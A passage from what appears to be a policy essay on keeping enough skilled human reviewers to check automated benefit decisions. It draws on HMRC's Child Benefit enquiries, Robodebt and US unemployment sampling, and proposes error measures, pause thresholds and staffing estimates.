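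An agency that can't find enough skilled reviewers can run a smaller programme. HMRC's pilot opened 3,656 enquiries in about ten months with 15 investigators, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. The rollout opened 5,240 in one week of October 2025. Based on Robodebt, Meers and colleagues recommended a gradual rollout where demand for help might overwhelm staff.

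A more serious objection is that AI may review decisions better than people do. Green points out that agencies often ask people to check systems that already outperform them. He thinks a trustworthy algorithm could do most or all of the work for decisions that need little discretion, and too much human involvement might make results worse.

The minimum is compatible with this because it does not require a person to approve every case. But Green requires the algorithm to be trustworthy, and the agency needs tests to establish that. When a reviewer and the software disagree, the agency should look for evidence that settles the matter, such as the employer's payroll record, rather than assume the reviewer is right. AI could do much of the collecting, which might reduce the 8.4 hours considerably. People would still have to check some of the AI's reviews, including those in which it found nothing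 wrong.

### What to measure

The sample gives an agency its error rate, but it also needs measures that show whether the reviewers are reliable and what happens to people outside the sample:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate by decision type and group | How often decisions are wrong, and for whom | Reviewers may share a misreading of the law |
| Reviewer disagreement | Whether two people with the same evidence reach the same answer | Both may make the same mistake |
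| Overturn rate, alongside the number of disputes | Whether challenged decisions hold up | It leaves out everyone who accepts a wrong decision |
| People who never respond | Who may lose money before anyone has seen their evidence | Some people don't reply because they know they are ineligible |
| Calls per open case | A new problem, within days | A confusing letter can produce calls even if the decision is right |
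| Detection delay | How long faults last | It covers only the faults the agency has found |
| Time to correct a decision | How long people wait for their money | An average hides the longest waits |

To measure disagreement, the agency can have a second person independently decide one in ten of the sampled cases. In the example, this adds 1,200 checks, which would require slightly more than one extra reviewer. The veterans' board never studied whether its judges decided similar cases consistently. Curda recommended that it do so, but the board disagreed with the recommendation.

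An agency should measure error rates separately for people who don't respond to reviewers. In the year to June 2023, American reviewers found errors in 14% of paid unemployment claims when the claimant answered their questions and in 25% when the claimant did not, according to the US Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B*. An agency that reported only the combined figure, 16%, would hide this difference. The difference doesn't prove that claimants who didn't answer were less honest, because claimants have to provide information to stay eligible and not answering can itself count against them.

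People whose claims the state has refused are even harder to reach. Reviewers did not interview 43% to 57% of them, depending on the reason for the refusal, though they can still ask employers and search the state's records. In *Workers Denied* (2025), the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, uses these samples to check how often states wrongly refuse claims.

HMRC lacked several of these measures. It tracked how many families were ineligible and how much money it saved, but could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average for their payments to resume, or how many had received the longer, 14-page letter.

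### When to pause

The National Audit Office and the Commonwealth Ombudsman leave it to agencies to decide when a programme has gone wrong enough to stop. An agency should choose its limits before launch, when nobody yet has results to defend. The numbers below are illustrative, for a type of decision that normally has an error rate of 3%:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A court, tribunal or government lawyer concludes that a rule in the software is unlawful | Pause decisions that depend on the rule until lawyers outside the programme have given a written answer |
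| After finding an error, reviewers find the same fault in at least two of ten similar files | Pause decisions of that kind |
| 15 errors in a quarter's 300 checks | Check another 300 within a month |
| 18 errors in 300 checks | Pause harmful decisions of that type |
| More than one call a week for every eight open cases | Stop opening cases while staff check 50 at random |
| The agency misses its minimum sample for a month | Stop expanding the programme |

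If the error rate is 3%, a sample of 300 checks has about a 0.5% chance of containing 18 or more errors. The agency takes 40 such samples a year, so it should expect a false alarm about once every five years. If the error rate doubled to 6%, a sample would reach 18 errors only slightly more than half the time, but it would reach 15 about four times in five. The lower limit therefore catches many of the faults that the higher one misses, but it also leads to one or two unnecessary extra samples a year. Both limits should be lower if a wrong decision could leave someone without any income.

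The agency should check decisions every week rather than wait until the end of the quarter. American states draw their samples of unemployment benefit cases weekly, partly because reviewers work more accurately when a case is recent. In the example, the agency would check about 23 decisions of each type a week and could trace the cause of an error straight away.

The limit on calls would have worked well for HMRC. In August and most of September 2025, HMRC never handled more than about one call a week for every ten open enquiries. In the week of 29 September it handled 1,131 calls on 8,668 enquiries, more than one for every eight. HMRC recognised the problem around the middle of October and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. If it had stopped on 6 October, about 14,200 of the 23,794 families would have kept their payments for the time being. The right limit is easy to choose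 in hindsight, though, and a different scheme might need another. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, so a limit on complaints would not have revealed the problem.

A pause can also hurt people, because applicants may have no money while they wait. The 52 reviewers could not replace the software. The agency makes about 1,900 decisions of each type a week. At 90 minutes per decision, the reviewers could make only 1,000 a week even if they did nothing else, so the queue would grow by about 900 people a week.

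The agency should therefore pause only the decisions that harm people. It can stop new debts and cuts, keep existing payments going and let the software continue to approve claims, as the US system for veterans' survivors does. If the software would have refused one claim in five, the agency would need 20 reviewers to decide roughly 385 cases a week. When the fault makes the software overpay, the agency will lose some money, and it should promise not to reclaim it from people who gave accurate information.

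HMRC restarted cautiously in March 2026. It gave families a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments, and opened only 50 enquiries a week, each with a quality check and follow-up contact. It doubled this to 100 a week from the second half of April.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A finance department can cut down to any published minimum. The American unemployment rules set a normal weekly sample as well as a minimum. Larger states normally check nine paid claims a week, and the US Department of Labor flags a state that checks fewer than six. A state can therefore drop to six in some weeks without being flagged, but it can't stay there because it must still complete 480 checks a year.

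If an agency defines its minimum as a list of tasks instead of a number of jobs, the minimum can grow with the agency's work. If the agency in the example added two new types of decision, it would have to do another 2,400 checks a year and would need 2.4 more reviewers. The agency could also make extra checks automatic after a major software update or a result above one of the limits.

Setting a minimum can also lead staff to do only the required checks and stop looking for other problems. *Due process and mass adjudication*, a study of three US federal agencies, describes years of unsuccessful attempts to balance speed and quality, with officials unclear about what their quality checks were for. The veterans' board used the same review to correct rulings and to produce a flattering accuracy rate. An agency can avoid that conflict by counting every error before anyone corrects it and by having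 reviewers report to someone outside the programme. It should not give managers a bonus for a low error rate.

### Why lost capacity is slow to rebuild

HMRC brought back one check quickly. By the end of October 2025 it had trained its new staff to carry out a simplified version of the payroll check, and by mid-November it had used the check to restore 5,327 payments. An agency may need only weeks to bring back work that it can reduce to a few clear instructions.

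Judgement takes longer to learn. Kathleen Romig estimates about two years for American claims staff. Suppose the agency in the example cuts its reviewers from 52 to 26 for one year. It keeps 12 of them checking the sample, which leaves 14 for disputes. Those 14 can decide 10,500 of the 30,000 disputes that arrive, so 19,500 people are still waiting at the end of the year.

The agency then hires 26 replacements, who work at half speed on average for two years while they learn. The backlog grows by another 9,750 disputes in each of those years and reaches 39,000. By then the agency has 52 trained reviewers again, but they would need a year to clear the backlog if they did nothing else. This assumes that nobody resigns and that training the newcomers takes none of the experienced reviewers' time.

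A manager facing that queue will be tempted to move the 12 sample reviewers to disputes, where they could decide 9,000 more a year. The queue would shrink, but the agency would stop measuring its error rate. If the software then developed a new fault, the agency would have to rely on disputes to find it, and thousands of them would be unread.

Hiring reviewers later can't fully repair such a gap, because some of the evidence may be gone by the time they recheck old decisions, as it was in Robodebt. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that UWV doesn't have enough staff to recheck all of its old decisions.
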